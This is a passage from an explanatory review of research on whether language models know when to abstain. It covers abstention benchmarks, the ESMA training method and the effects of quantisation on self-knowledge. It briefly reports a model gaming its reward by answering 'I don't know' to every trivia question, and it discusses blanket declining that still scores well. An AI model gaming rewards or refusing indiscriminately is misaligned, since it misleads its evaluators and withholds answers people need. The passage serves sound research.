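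A model can score high without being good at declining questions. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the original test appeared, with a score of 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than the next model. That implies it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it rarely declined a question it couldn't answer.

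Results from before the questions changed show that a small network can decline to answer very often. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, for Grok 4.20. By September, the lowest rate in its *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. The next two models had similar rates, 12% and 13%, although their names suggest that one has 3 billion parameters and the other 39 billion.

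MiniCPM's result doesn't show that it knows when to decline. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models in their original test.

### Unanswerable questions at known sizes

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with published sizes. It included over 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which the question doesn't give. It mixed these with answerable questions and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions to which a model did not give a definite answer.

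Going from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on the Llama models' average recall over the 20 datasets. Training models for step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, lowered recall by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary instruction-tuned models they came from, which have the same number of parameters (70 billion in one pair and 32 billion in the other). Recall fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training made the models more accurate. Letting the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write more before answering improved its accuracy further but left recall unchanged or made it worse.

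A version of each Tülu 3 model was released after each stage of training, which helps show when in training the change occurs. Training on example responses and then on human preferences raised recall on most kinds of unanswerable question. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems and similar tasks then lowered it.

Some of the loss probably occurs because the models don't act on uncertainty they do represent. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

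Recall alone can't show whether a model is good at recognizing unanswerable questions or just quick to decline, because a model that declines everything has a recall of 100%. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that are appropriate, helps distinguish the two. Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 56 of 1,000 answerable ones, giving it a recall of 50% and a precision of 90%. If it became readier to decline but no better at recognizing unanswerable questions, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions, raising its recall to 70% would also raise its mistaken abstentions to about 143, and its precision would fall to 83%.

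Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall with a new system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) without a significant fall in precision. This suggests the prompt did more than make models decline more often in general. But it described the kinds of question a model should not answer, so it may have given the models knowledge they lacked. The researchers doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

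Size may affect how well a model can use such instructions. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that explicit instructions to abstain helped smaller models less than more powerful ones. That result concerns older models, and more powerful models differ from smaller ones in training as well as size.

AbstentionBench also tests a different ability from recognising gaps in one's own knowledge, because a model can detect that a question omits the dog's weight without any information about what it has learned. The scoring is imperfect too, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each response as an abstention or not and matched human labels only 88% of the time.

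### Training a model to report what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Cognizant trained models to recognise their own gaps and measured that skill separately from willingness. They gave a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. Their measure is called type-2 sensitivity:

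z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

Here z is the same function as in the formula for d′. Sensitivity is zero if the model outputs "yes" equally often whether or not its answer is right. A general tendency to output "yes" raises both shares, so it has little effect on the difference. Unlike meta-d′, the measure doesn't require a choice between two alternatives.

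The training method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), works by trial and error:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Test each copy on 256 trivia questions, asking for the answer and separately whether it knows the answer.
3. Give one point for each right answer and one point for each "yes" or "no" that matches the result.
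4. Move the original model's parameters towards the changes in the copies that scored above average, and away from the changes in those that scored below average.
5. Repeat this 750 times.

The point for right answers prevents a form of cheating. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its "no" correct every time. With both points available, "no" earns one point whether the model's answer is right or wrong, while "yes" earns two points if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. The model therefore does best by saying "yes" whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

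The table shows what happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| Share of all questions | Before ESMA | After ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and says it knows | 25% | 24% |
| Right, but says it doesn't know | 18% | 18% |
| Wrong, but says it knows | 29% | 14% |
| Wrong, and says it doesn't know | 28% | 45% |

Sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.93. The model claimed to know 58% of its right answers before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it claimed to know fell from 50% to 23%. If it had only become more reluctant to say "yes", it would also have claimed to know far fewer of its right answers.

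Training for abstention had a very different effect. The researchers took the base version of the same model and applied R-Tuning, a method by Hanning Zhang and colleagues (2024) that teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The model's score on R-Tuning's own measure of abstention rose from 15% to 93%, but its sensitivity fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and its accuracy halved. The exact sensitivity after training is unreliable because the published figures imply that the model said "yes" to only about one question in 200. Still, the model became very willing to decline and showed no sign of being better at judging when to do so.

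Training for calibration improved skill slightly. A method by Kapoor and colleagues (2024) cut the instruction-tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.804 to 0.078 but raised its sensitivity only from 0.20 to 0.43.

### Whether higher accuracy explains the gain

ESMA also made most of the larger models more accurate. The table includes two 14-billion-parameter models, one from Qwen2.5 and one from the older Qwen1.5 family. For the AUROC, a model's confidence is the probability it gave to "yes".

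| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Sensitivity, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 43%, 42% | 0.20, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36%, 51% | 0.29, 1.02 | 0.60, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50%, 61% | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.68, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69%, 76% | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 47%, 59% | 0.21, 0.88 | 0.65, 0.74 |

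The smallest model clearly gained sensitivity even though its accuracy fell slightly. Rewarding that model only for right answers raised its accuracy to 44% but its sensitivity to only 0.24. At 3 billion parameters, a standard reinforcement-learning method called GRPO raised sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.87 while accuracy fell from 36% to 35%. ESMA's sensitivity at that size was only 0.15 higher than GRPO's, despite its much higher accuracy.

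There is no such check for the 14-billion-parameter models, and their higher accuracy could have inflated the gain. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which makes it doubtful that accuracy measured only knowledge. Some models may have known answers but given them in a form that the marking program rejected. If so, some of their "yes" replies were true but counted as false claims, and learning to give shorter or clearer answers would raise accuracy and sensitivity together.

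The strongest check used invented events, which the model could not have met before. The researchers taught the smallest Qwen2.5 about these events and then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. The model's accuracy on the invented facts stayed at about 51%, while its sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.65. ESMA had never trained it to say whether it knew those facts, so it can't simply have memorised which ones to claim to know.

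### The effect of size before and after training

The two 14-billion-parameter models had very different sensitivities before ESMA, 0.90 and 0.21. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was about as accurate as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 (50% and 47%) but three times as sensitive. The difference in training between the two generations is the more likely cause.

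The gap is narrower in the models' probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.65. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.54, well above the 0.21 for the older model's replies. The older model apparently had information about its errors that its "yes" and "no" replies didn't reflect. ESMA may therefore have worked partly by making the model use information it already had.

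Among the Qwen2.5 models, sensitivity before training rose steadily with size, from 0.20 to 0.90. After training, it was between 0.93 and 1.02 at every size. The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up level with one more than nine times its size, and slightly above that larger model's score before training. The earlier trend with size therefore cannot be explained by this skill requiring more than 1.5 billion parameters.

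The comparison between small and large models is still not quite fair. A more accurate model may have fewer obvious errors left to recognise, so equal sensitivity could hide an advantage of size. The same caution applies to the commercial models in the study. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sensitivities of 0.94 and 0.95, about the same as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly.

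Larger models may also be better at applying what they learned from trivia to questions that require reasoning. On the grade-school science questions of ARC-Challenge, the trained models' sensitivity was 0.22 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.39 at 3 billion and 0.53 at 7 billion. On three other sets of factual questions, sensitivity did not rise steadily with size. Three models from one family are too few to establish that size improves transfer to reasoning questions.

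### Storing each parameter with fewer bits

Quantisation keeps the number of parameters fixed but lowers the upper limit on how much information a network can hold. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 bits per parameter and in a compressed format that averages slightly under 6. Both versions answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, with confidence measured as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

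The comparison came from an attempt to improve the model's self-knowledge in science, its weakest subject by M-ratio. Training on 651 examples doubled the gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers but did not improve meta-d′, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Cacioli had found the weakness in the compressed model but tested the training on the 16-bit version, and then discovered that the two versions had different M-ratios.

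| Subject | M-ratio, under 6 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, under 6 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The paper's main finding, that quantisation rearranges self-knowledge across subjects, depends entirely on the M-ratio, which Cacioli later stopped using for open-ended questions like these. Arts had the lowest M-ratio in one version of the model and the highest in the other, and the rank correlation between the two versions was zero. The order of the subjects by AUROC was the same in both. The M-ratio divides by d′, which in arts was 0.89 in the compressed model and 0.56 at 16 bits, so the ratio changed sharply even though confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The paper itself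 recommends AUROC over the M-ratio for comparisons across formats.

The average AUROC, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, was 0.663 in the compressed model and 0.668 at 16 bits. Removing nearly two-thirds of the stored bits made no measurable difference to discrimination. The paper dates from April 2026, three months before Cacioli corrected the marking in the study of four models, and a similar fault could affect these AUROCs too.

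This is weaker evidence against a capacity limit than it seems, because the compressed model may have lost little of its stored knowledge. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce storage capacity, but rounding to 4 bits removed most of it. A format with nearly 6 bits falls between these, so compressing to 4 bits or fewer would be a stronger test.

Cacioli cites Proskurina and colleagues (2024), who found that 4-bit quantisation lowered models' confidence in right answers and increased calibration error, with the largest effect where the original model was already unsure. A developer could correct a general loss of confidence with a formula. Finding out whether 4-bit models also become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones would require comparing their AUROCs with those of the original models on the same questions, ideally at several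 model sizes.
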